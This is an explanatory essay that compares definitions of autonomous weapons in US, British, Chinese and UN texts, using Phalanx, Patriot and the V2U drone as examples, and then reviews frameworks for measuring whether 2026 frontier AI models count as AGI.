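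Weapons like Phalanx do not need the review. The 2023 directive exempts supervised weapons that defend crewed ships or bases against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target equipment and not people. The 2012 directive had a similar exemption, which also excluded weapons that select people as targets. In 2023 the Pentagon extended it to supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. A weapon that selects people as targets is not exempt, but officials could still approve it.

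### Why one weapon can fall under several headings

Patriot is semi-autonomous when an operator must approve each launch and an operator-supervised autonomous weapon in automatic mode, although the machine and its software are the same in both cases. The directive's policy section, reproduced online in AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), requires the senior review for weapons with both kinds of mode unless an exemption applies. Otherwise a developer could avoid the review by adding a semi-autonomous mode.

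Some classifications depend on how soldiers use a weapon. A "fire and forget" missile finds its target after launch without further help. Under the directive, it is still semi-autonomous if the crew follow procedures that make it likely only their chosen target will be in view when the missile starts searching. If they fired the same missile into an area without having chosen a target, it would select one itself.

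Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives other examples. The Altius drones, made by the American company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission by themselves. Anduril has marketed them as having an operator who supervises and can intervene, which would make them operator-supervised. But its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final decision to attack, so by that account they are semi-autonomous. Israel's Harpy has arguably been autonomous since the early 1990s, because it searches for enemy radars and attacks any it detects.

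Outsiders may find it hard to tell which mode a weapon was in. A 2021 United Nations report described the possible use of autonomous weapons in Libya, including a Turkish drone called Kargu-2. Some analysts concluded that it had attacked without a link to an operator. The manufacturer disputes this and says a person carries out the drone's strikes. Examining a wreck could reveal the drone's capabilities, but not necessarily whether a person or the drone chose the target.

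### The 2026 order to update the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), also requires an annual review of the directive because AI is changing quickly. It calls for faster adoption of AI throughout national security, and for systems that are reliable, controllable and consistent with the chain of command. It does not state which definitions or approval rules the Pentagon should change.

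Some members of Congress worried about the speed. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democrat, wrote to the Pentagon to ask how it would keep foreign adversaries from manipulating autonomous weapons into hitting friendly forces or civilians. In an interview for NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, he argued that removing people from decisions to kill would make it easier to go to war. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official, was less concerned about an update because he expected the military to want reliable weapons, but he thought Congress should write the human role in decisions about force into law.

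A defence official told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". People usually take this phrase to mean that a person decides on each attack, but the directive does not require this. It sets out how officials can approve weapons that select and engage targets without further human intervention. The official's statement is true only if "in the loop" includes a person who activates the weapon and remains responsible for it.

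Just Security made one of several proposals for the new rules. It recommends keeping the existing categories but clarifying "specific target group", the term that separates many semi-autonomous weapons from autonomous ones. The directive gives "a particular formation of enemy tanks" as an example of such a group, and excludes a general type of target, such as one model of tank. Suppose a commander sends drones to attack a formation seen 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may search for the tanks one by one. If so, they would be choosing among whatever tanks they find, which is close to what an autonomous weapon does.

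Other proposals concern software that helps people choose targets but doesn't fire anything. The House Armed Services Committee wanted to extend the directive to AI that supports mission planning or recommends targets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the magazine that this would be a "big change". Planning normally involves many people with different expertise who check one another, but it is almost impossible to tell how an AI system reached its recommendation. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a similar problem on a small scale because they had to act on a classification they could not check.

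The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed turning much of the directive into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), its draft would require that operators be able to supervise the weapons, end an engagement and take manual control. The weapons would have to record how they selected targets, and the Pentagon would have to collect data on failures and near misses. The draft would forbid autonomous systems and AI to make any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The office that would test the weapons under realistic conditions faced a two-thirds cut in its proposed budget, which makes it doubtful that the office could do the job.

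As of early December 2026, three months after the deadline for an update, the 2023 directive appears to be the latest public version. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or updated the directive without publishing it.

### Weapons that learn to recognise targets

Phalanx and Patriot follow rules that people wrote in advance to specify when to fire. Harpy works similarly, by matching radar signals against stored descriptions. However, not all autonomous weapons follow hand-written rules.

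Rules work well when a target has a simple signature, such as high speed toward the ship, but they work badly for recognising a tank in a camera image, because the tank looks different from every side, in shadow or half hidden behind a wall. Developers therefore use learned systems instead of writing down what a tank looks like. They show a neural network many pictures that people have labelled, and training adjusts the network's internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels.

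The V2U, a Russian drone that destroys itself when it attacks, is a recent example. Russia deployed it in February 2025, and it can operate where jamming cuts off radio control. Just Security reports that it can use AI to find, select and attack targets without an operator. Ukraine's military intelligence agency examined captured drones and reported in June 2025 that they contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer module suited to running neural networks. The agency concluded that the drone probably navigates by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the terrain. These findings come from Russia's opponent in the war. There are no public figures on how often the V2U picks the wrong target.

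Machine learning makes a weapon's behavior harder to predict. An engineer can read Phalanx's criteria and work out whether it would fire at an object with a given speed and heading. A neural network's output instead depends on a very large number of values that mean little on their own. If most of the tanks in its training pictures stood in open fields, the network may have learned to identify tanks partly by the field around them. Its developers might not find out until it failed to recognize a tank in a town or mistook a tractor in a field for a tank.

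Testing also becomes harder with images. Engineers can test a speed limit by trying objects just above and just below it, but images offer no such short list of cases. A black-and-white picture of only 100 by 100 points, with 256 shades of grey, can take about 10^24,082 forms, so testers can only try a sample. If a system makes no mistakes on 1,000 randomly chosen test images, they can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below about 0.3 per cent. Even an error rate of 0.3 per cent across the 41,000 coalition sorties of 2003 would mean about 120 mistakes.

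Even this figure holds only if the battlefield resembles the test images and nobody is trying to fool the system. An enemy will try, as researchers did with KataGo, and can paint, cover or imitate vehicles to do it.

Some of the Pentagon's testing rules suit rule-following systems better than neural networks. The U.S. Department of Defense's 2012 rules required testers to check for new "operating states" after a software change, and for changes in how the weapon moves between states. This is manageable for a weapon that searches, tracks and fires, but retraining a neural network could change which vehicles it mistakes for tanks without adding any new states. The 2023 version also requires monitoring for changes in a weapon's data inputs, and for weapons with AI it asks for resistance to deliberate deception. It requires a new senior review if changes to the algorithms "substantially differ"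 from what officials approved. It is unclear how much retraining this allows without a new review.

A rule-following weapon is not always safer than one that learns. The people who wrote Patriot's criteria could read all of them and still did not foresee that the system would mistake a Tornado for a missile. A learned system that could tell the two apart might have prevented the deaths. The advantage of written rules is that investigators can find and correct the faulty one afterwards.

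Learned recognition does not make a weapon autonomous either. In Operation Spiderweb, a Ukrainian attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, the drones could identify targets using computer vision and keep flying after losing their radio signal. According to Just Security, operators still selected the final groups of targets. Learned recognition and autonomy are independent, as the table shows.

| | A person selects the target | The weapon selects the target |
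|---|---|---|
| Rule-following | Patriot when an operator approves each launch | Phalanx and Patriot in automatic mode, Harpy |
| Learned | The drones in Operation Spiderweb | V2U, as reported |

Learning also adds very little breadth. The V2U may recognise several kinds of vehicle and find its way over terrain, so it can do more than Phalanx, but it cannot write a report, diagnose an illness or plan a campaign. Better recognition would make it more competent, but it would still be a narrow system, even though the US executive branch has called all AI "Super Intelligence" since September 2026.

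The most general AI systems the US military uses are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, and their known role is to assist people. During the war with Iran in 2026, models such as Anthropic's Claude helped analyse data and identify likely targets, NOTUS reports. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* notes that the Pentagon is not publicly known to use any frontier model within an autonomous weapon. Anthropic had refused to allow that use of Claude. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that autonomous weapons might prove critical for national defence, but argued frontier models were not yet reliable enough to power fully autonomous ones.

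## British and Chinese definitions of autonomous weapons that require understanding or learning

Under the US and Red Cross definitions, a weapon counts as autonomous if it chooses its targets and attacks them by itself. Britain and China have both used definitions that also require it to understand or to learn. Phalanx does not meet either definition, and probably no weapon in service does.

### The British definition of 2011

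The UK Ministry of Defence's *The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011) is a doctrine note on drones. Its purpose was to prompt debate, and the ministry did not present it as an agreed position. It distinguishes two kinds of machine:

- An **automated system** responds to its sensors by following "a pre-defined set of rules". Anyone who knows the rules can predict what it will do.
- An **autonomous system** "is capable of understanding higher level intent and direction". It uses this understanding, and what it perceives around it, to choose between courses of action. It does not depend on human oversight, though people may still oversee it. Its overall activity is predictable, but its individual actions may not be.

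Suppose a commander wants a drone to keep a road open for a convoy. An automated drone would need someone to turn this order into rules, such as which route to fly and which vehicles to report. An autonomous drone would have to work out for itself that a broken-down lorry and an ambush both block the road but call for different responses.

The ministry added that autonomous systems "will, in effect, be self-aware" and must understand a situation as well as a human does. They would respond at least as well as an aircraft with a pilot on board. The ministry did not explain "self-aware" in the note, and the term may only mean that the machine tracks its own state and surroundings.

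Under this definition, a machine must be competent to count as autonomous. The definition requires less breadth than artificial general intelligence, because a drone could understand a mission as well as a pilot does and still be unable to diagnose an illness. But understanding what a commander wants takes a lot of general knowledge. Wyatt objects in *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?* that the definition seems to require a self-awareness that "bleeds into the field of general artificial intelligence".

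The ministry distinguished "automatic" from "autonomous" because companies were using the words interchangeably, sometimes for the same aircraft, and because the distinction had moral and legal consequences. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to verify before an attack that the target is military, and to avoid disproportionate harm to civilians. The ministry thought that a machine would probably need artificial intelligence to make such judgments, and reported a consensus that artificial intelligence was 5 to 15 years away. Until then, it expected people to intervene at key stages of most armed missions.

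However, the definition lets a weapon do a great deal without counting as autonomous. The ministry wrote that a system with very complex rules is still only automated if it can be shown to follow them and lacks human-level understanding. By this test, no drone in service or development in 2011 was autonomous. In the same note, the ministry called it "only a small technical step" to let a drone fire based on its own sensor data without asking a human. Such a drone could still count as automated. The ministry said it did not intend to develop such weapons, but it could change that policy, and the definition would not have prevented it from doing so.

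The ministry did not keep to its own definition either. In the chapter on law, it wrote that "a degree of autonomous operation is probably achievable now" where targets are easy to tell apart and few other objects are nearby. Here "autonomous" must have its ordinary meaning, acting without a person, because the ministry had just ruled out human-level understanding for the time being.

Wyatt also doubts that any state would want a weapon whose actions it could not predict. This objection is less convincing, because the ministry expected an autonomous system's overall activity to be predictable. Commanders already accept this from pilots, who follow orders but decide many details themselves. Wyatt's better point is that the definition does not cover the weapons that states are developing.

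### The House of Lords and the government's replies

In April 2018 the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence made a similar criticism in its report *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* It found that the British definition differed from those of most other governments and recommended that military and AI experts write a new one. The government replied that the ministry had no plans to change its definition.

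Another Lords committee examined AI in weapon systems in *Proceed with Caution* (2023). By then the government had no working definition of an autonomous weapon. The committee proposed defining a fully autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage targets with lethal force without further interaction by an operator. In 2024 the government declined to adopt an official definition, partly because it feared that a definition could become the starting point for a treaty ban.

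The UK Ministry of Defence replaced the 2011 note with *Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, which it later withdrew in favour of its general doctrine on air power. Since 2022, British policy has relied on human involvement instead of a definition of autonomy. The government does not rule out AI in weapons, but opposes weapons that identify, select and attack targets without human involvement appropriate to the context.

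### China's five criteria

China set out its definition in a 2018 paper for United Nations talks held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. The paper, which Lawfare quotes, gives five characteristics of lethal autonomous weapons. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) repeats them in almost the same words:

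- **Lethality:** the weapon carries enough explosive, or has other means, to kill.
- **Autonomy:** people do not intervene or exercise control "during the entire process of executing a task".
- **Impossibility of termination:** nobody can stop the weapon once it has started.
- **Indiscriminate killing:** it kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets".
- **Evolution:** by interacting with its environment, it can learn by itself and expand its abilities "in a way exceeding human expectations".

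The wording on evolution refers to human expectations, not human abilities, so a weapon could meet the criterion without being superintelligent. A drone that learned to find hidden guns by following supply lorries, a method its makers had never thought of, might meet it and still be a worse scout than a trained soldier. A superintelligence that stopped learning when it entered service would not meet it.

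The criterion also appears to require learning during use. The V2U, the Russian drone that reportedly recognises targets with a neural network, learned to do so in training. No public evidence shows that it keeps learning in flight, so it may not evolve in China's sense. How much a weapon would have to learn is unclear, and in 2022 China itself called for "more specific evaluation criteria on autonomy and evolution".

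Few weapons, if any, have all five characteristics. Wyatt points out that Phalanx fails on termination because a person can override it. A landmine that nobody can switch off is far simpler than Phalanx but comes closer to meeting the definition. It is lethal, needs no human control, cannot be stopped and explodes whether a soldier or a child steps on it, so evolution is the only criterion it clearly fails.

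Wyatt also objects that the paper does not specify whether "task" means a single decision to fire or a whole mission. Wyatt adds that a ban limited to indiscriminate weapons would change little, because international humanitarian law already forbids weapons that cannot be used with discrimination.

China's diplomacy in 2018 made critics more suspicious. According to CNAS's *China’s Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018), China announced on 13 April that it wanted a treaty banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not their development. On the same day, China's air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. The two announcements do not strictly contradict each other, because China's definition of an autonomous weapon excludes a swarm that people can recall. For the same reason, the proposed ban would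 have restricted China little.

### China's change of approach in 2022

In the 2022 paper, China instead used the five criteria to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it proposed that states prohibit. It proposed that they regulate "acceptable" ones. These may be highly autonomous, but they must always remain under human control and comply with humanitarian law, and people must be able to suspend them at any time.

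China's use of the word now allows a weapon to be autonomous without learning anything, which its 2018 criteria did not. This brings its usage closer to the American one, though China left the general definition open for further discussion. Its proposed ban, modelled on the existing protocol against blinding lasers, remains as narrow as before and covers only weapons with "all of the five characteristics".

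Many weapons could fall between the acceptable and unacceptable categories. A drone that keeps flying after jamming has cut its radio link may be impossible to suspend, in which case it does not count as acceptable. If it attacks only certain kinds of vehicle and does not learn in use, it does not count as unacceptable either. More recently, China (2025) told the convention's members in more general terms that military AI should contribute to peace, comply with international law and minimise collateral casualties.

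### Two weapons under each definition

The table applies the definitions to Phalanx in automatic mode and to the V2U.

| Definition | Phalanx | V2U, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Selects and engages targets by itself (United States, Red Cross) | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| Britain, 2011 | Automated | Not autonomous, but doubtful as "automated" |
| China, 2018 | Not autonomous: people can stop it and it does not learn | Not autonomous: it selects targets and is not known to learn in use |
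| China, 2022 | Acceptable, or merely automatic | In neither category if nobody can stop it |

The result for Phalanx under the British definition comes from the ministry, which listed it among "fully automated weapon systems". For China in 2022, two answers are possible because China also asked the talks to distinguish automatic weapons from autonomous ones but gave no test for telling them apart.

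The V2U fits neither British category well. It is not autonomous, because it cannot understand a commander's intent. But an automated system is supposed to be predictable to anyone who knows its rules, and nobody can read a neural network's rules in that way. The network's calculations are fixed after training, so it arguably follows rules, but its developers would still have to run it on an image to find out what it would do. In 2011 the ministry expected machines to follow increasingly complex rules and eventually to develop human-like understanding. It did not provide for a machine that learns to recognise targets without understanding anything.

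### Arguments for a high or a low bar

The main argument against requiring understanding or learning is that a state can then oppose autonomous weapons that nobody has while it builds weapons that choose their own targets. *The new UK joint doctrine note, definitions of autonomy, and human control*, by the campaign group Article 36, makes this case against a later British paper that still required systems to understand intent. The group would have welcomed Britain's promise not to develop lethal autonomous weapons if the definition had not been "so far-fetched". It argued that Britain had put the problem so far in the future that weapons close to completion would escape scrutiny. Lawfare likewise considers China's criteria very narrow.

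Defenders of a demanding definition answer that a looser one would include defensive weapons that have been in service for decades. The British ministry gave the example of Phalanx and C-RAM, a related system that protected bases in Afghanistan from rockets and mortar shells. People could not have responded to incoming fire in time, and the ministry judged that the harm from leaving C-RAM's automatic mode off justified the risk of collateral damage. China argued in 2022 that general prohibitions could weaken legitimate defence. A weapon may be autonomous at one stage of an attack, such as observing, without being indiscriminate.

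These are good reasons to allow Phalanx, but they do not show that it isn't autonomous. The US directive calls supervised defensive weapons autonomous and then exempts many of them from its special review, so a wide definition need not lead to a wide ban. Defenders of a narrower definition could reasonably reply that this works for a government writing its own rules, whereas in treaty talks every exemption has to be negotiated, and campaigners may try to ban whatever the definition covers. But states could exempt weapons according to what they attack and where. China's own distinctions would allow this, since they separate defensive weapons from offensive ones, and weapons used against equipment from those used against people.

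Intelligence is a poor test for which weapons to regulate as autonomous, because a weapon can be dangerous without much of it. The Patriot missile system that killed Lieutenant White in 2003 followed rules, so the British definition would class it as automated. Requiring a high level of intelligence would exclude it from any special regulations for autonomous weapons.

There is still a case for treating machines that understand orders as a separate group. The ministry held that legal responsibility lies with the last person to authorise an activity, and acknowledged that this assumes the system will behave predictably afterwards. Unlike Phalanx, a machine that interprets a broad order might pursue it in a way the commander never meant. This problem is less remote than it was in 2011, since AI agents now carry out tasks described in ordinary language. But the group would need its own name.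 If "autonomous" means "able to understand", people have no word for the simpler weapons that fire by themselves, and may overestimate the intelligence of any weapon called autonomous.

### The UN text of September 2026

On 4 September 2026 the UN group of government experts adopted a description of lethal autonomous weapons that requires neither understanding nor learning. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by Aurel Sari, quotes it from paragraph 25 of the group's report. The description covers a combination of weapons and other technology "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" in a way that causes loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. The group worked by consensus, so neither Britain nor China blocked this less demanding description.

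The United Nations (2026) transcript of the debate on 31 August shows that many delegations wanted to avoid a narrow description. Germany said the description should be broader rather than too narrow, and Nigeria praised the draft as "technologically neutral", meaning that it did not depend on a weapon's inner workings. Before the group adopted the paragraph, its chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, stated his interpretation for the record. He said that a system's capability is what counts, and that the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a system's purpose or primary function, according to a United Nations transcript.

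On this reading, Phalanx probably qualifies. Its main purpose is to destroy missiles, but it can also shoot down an aircraft with people on board. If "identifying" means recognising what an object is, Phalanx does not qualify, but the chair's explanation favours a looser meaning. He said that the paragraph covers systems that pick their targets from a set of potential targets or by their characteristics.

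According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, delegations had already argued at length in September 2025 over whether to add "identify" to an earlier draft that mentioned only selecting and engaging. The chair put the word back in the draft of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025).

By August 2026, the main disagreement about scope was over how precisely people must choose the targets. Paragraph 25 excludes weapons that attack a specific target, or a "specific group of targets", that people have selected. The chair explained that the people behind the attack must have determined this group themselves, for example by choosing a particular formation. If they specify only a class of target and the weapon chooses within it, the exclusion does not apply. The V2U would therefore be covered if, as reported, it picks its own targets.

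Ireland saw a loophole in the exclusion, because the operator's original assessment of the targets may become less accurate the longer a weapon searches and the farther it travels. Brazil had proposed addressing this with wording that referred to the time and circumstances of the attack. Bangladesh preferred "a group of specific targets", to make clear that a human must have determined each target, not just the group. The text kept the chair's wording, which leaves the same doubt about a scattered formation as the US directive does.

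Sari raises a different problem, which gives some support to those who worry that definitions set the bar too low. Earlier drafts required the weapon and its components to be "functionally integrated", but the final text requires only that they operate together. The chair said the meaning was the same. Sari doubts this, because armed forces increasingly connect sensors, computers and weapons in large networks whose members change from one attack to the next. A sensor that is not a weapon could count as part of an autonomous weapon system merely because it can supply data for an attack. It might then need the legal review that international law requires for new weapons. Sari's concern is how many things the description covers, so requiring the weapon to be more intelligent would be an odd way to address it.

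The group did not decide what states may do with the weapons it described. The chair called the paragraph a "working characterization". Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new legal obligations and did not require constant, direct human control at every stage of a weapon's use. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), nevertheless considered it a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations and urged states to start them at the convention's review conference in November. Opposition from the United States and Russia kept the conference from agreeing to do so, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The description is not binding, and governments can still use their own definitions.

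## The strongest AI models of 2026: where human-level AI ends and superintelligence begins

Stockfish, Phalanx and the V2U each do one kind of job, so they are clearly not generally intelligent. Frontier models are harder to classify. The same model can draft a contract, find a bug in a program and prove a theorem, doing some of these tasks better than most people and others worse. Whether it counts as artificial general intelligence (AGI) depends on which measure is used, and researchers have proposed several.

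### Ranking a system against skilled adults

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) grades a system's competence by the percentage of people it matches or outperforms, and separately classifies the system as narrow or general. Its examples date from 2023.

| Level | Competence | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
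| 0: No AI | Not graded | Calculator software | Online workers who do small tasks by hand |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammar checkers | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
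| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | Stockfish, AlphaFold (which predicts the shapes of proteins) | None yet: this would be superintelligence |

The percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill. For example, a system's written English is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. A Competent AGI would therefore translate as well as the median translator and program as well as the median programmer, though hardly anyone can do both.

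A general system reaches a level by performing at that level on "most" cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues do not set a percentage, but they expect it to be very high, though below 100 because people's abilities are uneven too. They treat physical tasks as optional but consider it essential that a system can learn new skills and ask for help when needed. Their top level is less demanding than Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, since a system could reach it by outperforming everyone by a small margin.

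Autonomy has its own scale, also numbered from 0 to 5. At level 0 a person does everything. At level 1 the AI is a tool for small parts of a task, at level 2 a consultant that contributes when asked, and at level 3 a collaborator on equal terms. At level 4 the AI leads and a person guides it, and at level 5 it is a fully autonomous agent. Morris and colleagues write that greater capability "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy, though designers may choose a lower one. They expect level 5 to need an Exceptional AGI or a superintelligence. Phalanx is very simple and fires without approval, but it is not at level 5. Their level 5 assumes that the system does what people want without constant oversight and consults them when it should, and Phalanx does neither.

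*The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) objects that these levels describe how people choose to use a system, and proposes measuring whether the system starts tasks on its own. A model that works for days on an assigned task but never starts one unprompted would score low on this scale despite being very capable.

### Scoring ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its method is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory from psychology, which sorts mental abilities into broad groups, drawing on more than a century of research into patterns in people's test results. Hendrycks and colleagues adapt the tests to AI and make ten abilities worth 10 points each, so that a score of 100 means AGI. They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from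 2025.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 had already earned all 10 points for mathematics, so a later model that solves problems no mathematician could solve gets the same 10. This cap keeps exceptional ability in one field from making up for weakness in others. The score also leaves out autonomy. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, notes that Hendrycks and colleagues do not state whether a system passes if it performs only when prompted.

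GPT-5's zero for storing memories means that it could not reliably retain what it learned from recent experience. This lowers a plain total by only 10 points, so a model with full marks for everything else would score 90 even though it could never learn a new job by doing it. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) offers an alternative to the plain total. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, is a simple way to make weaknesses count for more. A single zero makes the whole result zero. Nine scores of 10 and one of 1 give 7.9 out of 10, compared with a plain average of 9.1.

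### A profile instead of a total

In March 2026 a group at Google DeepMind proposed doing without a total. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, divide cognition into ten faculties:

- Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning.
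- Two combine the others: problem solving and social cognition.

People and AI systems would take the same unpublished tests under the same conditions. The human sample would represent adults who have at least finished secondary school. The resulting profile would show the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms in each faculty. Burnell and colleagues expect a system with a serious weakness in even one faculty to fail at some real tasks that most people can do. Their published profiles are hypothetical because learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition still lack good tests.

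They describe a system that scores above the median in all ten faculties as matching at least half of the sample. This is true for each faculty separately, but few people are above the median in all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be. The faculties are related, as the general factor *g* suggests. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a normal distribution, the figure would be one in eleven. A machine built to match the "average adult" in every faculty would then be more capable all round than about nine adults in ten.

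### What the models of late 2026 can do

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, at which point the equations no longer describe a real fluid. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI's system proved this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours. They used an unreleased model more capable than GPT-6 Astra, the company's best public model at the time. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

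Credit for the proof is disputed. Scientific American reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning of a method he and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic were using on a related problem. OpenAI denies this. It acknowledges that a rumour about solved prize problems prompted its effort, but says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work. The dispute does not affect whether the proof is correct.

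Besides Navier–Stokes, Genewein and colleagues list a Lean-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers, and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI's models produced in one batch. In software, they cite the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks.

Proofs mostly test deep knowledge of an established field, while ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out the rules of unfamiliar, game-like environments by experimenting.

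The score depends partly on the setup. OpenAI raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6, by changing two settings, one of which let the model keep its previous reasoning. Burnell and colleagues favour testing a whole system with its built-in tools, since that is what people use. They concede that this is like deciding someone has become more intelligent because they now have a calculator.

### Easy questions and hard jobs

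The same models still make mistakes on simple questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 such questions, in 136 groups of four close variants. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8 per cent of the time. The paper also measured the chance that a model answers all four variants correctly four times each, which takes 16 right answers. On this stricter measure, the five best models averaged 86 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4 per cent.

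About 73 per cent of the wrong answers from all 18 models came from misreading images, for example by miscounting objects or misjudging where an arrow points. In another 8 per cent, the model overlooked a changed detail and answered a more familiar version of the question, such as the original version of an altered riddle.

People often quote the 86 per cent against claims of human-level AI, but it measures how far the models are from a perfect score, not how they compare with people. Kelly and colleagues asked people to answer the original question from each group, and a single person got 90.8 per cent right. This figure overstates people's ability, because the researchers kept only questions that at least three of four people had solved. GPT-6.2 Astra therefore beats the typical person on questions chosen for being easy for people and hard for earlier models. Nobody asked people to repeat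 the test, so their consistency is unknown.

People and models fail on different tasks. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, whereas counting objects was among the easiest tasks for people and the hardest for models. An employer can usually guess which tasks a human worker will find difficult, but will often guess wrong about a model that can prove theorems and still miscount the keys on a ring.

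AI models show larger gaps in ability on longer jobs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed, unaided, 46 per cent of the research tasks given to them in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that results behind this average varied by type of task. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

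These are jobs for specialists at a leading laboratory, so an average adult would complete almost none of them. Even the time estimates depend on who does the work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also grades tasks by how long people take, and its "two-hour" task would take two hours for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer. An experienced insider might need much less time. METR draws its tasks mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and expects results in other kinds of work to differ enormously.

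Business decisions are one field where experts were still well ahead of AI models in August 2026. *EuroExec* (2026) compares frontier models with qualified people on decisions that European executives make. The best models solved only slightly more than half of the easiest questions. The study came out before GPT-6.2 Astra, so the gap may have narrowed.

### Below AGI, at AGI or beyond it

In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that GPT-4 and similar models were already AGI. As Morris and colleagues summarise the argument, generality is the key property of AGI, and these models could discuss a wide range of topics, carry out many kinds of task, work in several languages and learn a new task from a few examples. Morris and colleagues replied that a system must also do these things reliably, and they rated the models of 2023 as Emerging. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment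 and Governance* (2025) reports the same rating for systems from around 2024.

The reply was strong in 2023, when models often got simple arithmetic wrong. It is weaker now that GPT-6.2 Astra makes fewer mistakes than people on questions meant to expose its weaknesses.

The case that AGI has not arrived now rests more on how models learn. Genewein and colleagues note that a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed once people start using it. A model can keep notes or look things up, but it doesn't build skill on the job as a new employee does. They report a fairly broad consensus that the present approach can't produce AGI without additions such as continual learning and more reliable decisions in interactive settings. The version of their paper in which they wrote this cites the Navier–Stokes proof, so they still held this view after learning of the proof.

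*Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) emphasises metacognition instead. In one example, from March 2026 or earlier, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code kept producing invalid chess positions. It had already loaded software that could have checked them, but it kept using the failing method. A competent person would have tried something else after a few attempts. OpenAI's figures show that agents still fail at many long tasks, but the percentages alone are not enough to establish whether poor metacognition is the cause.

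Much of this disagreement is about the standard of comparison. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects definitions of AGI, one of which requires a machine to perform all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans. By that standard, AGI would already be close to superintelligence. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Morris and colleagues place this definition at their fourth level, Exceptional. Hendrycks and colleagues require only the abilities of one well-educated adult.

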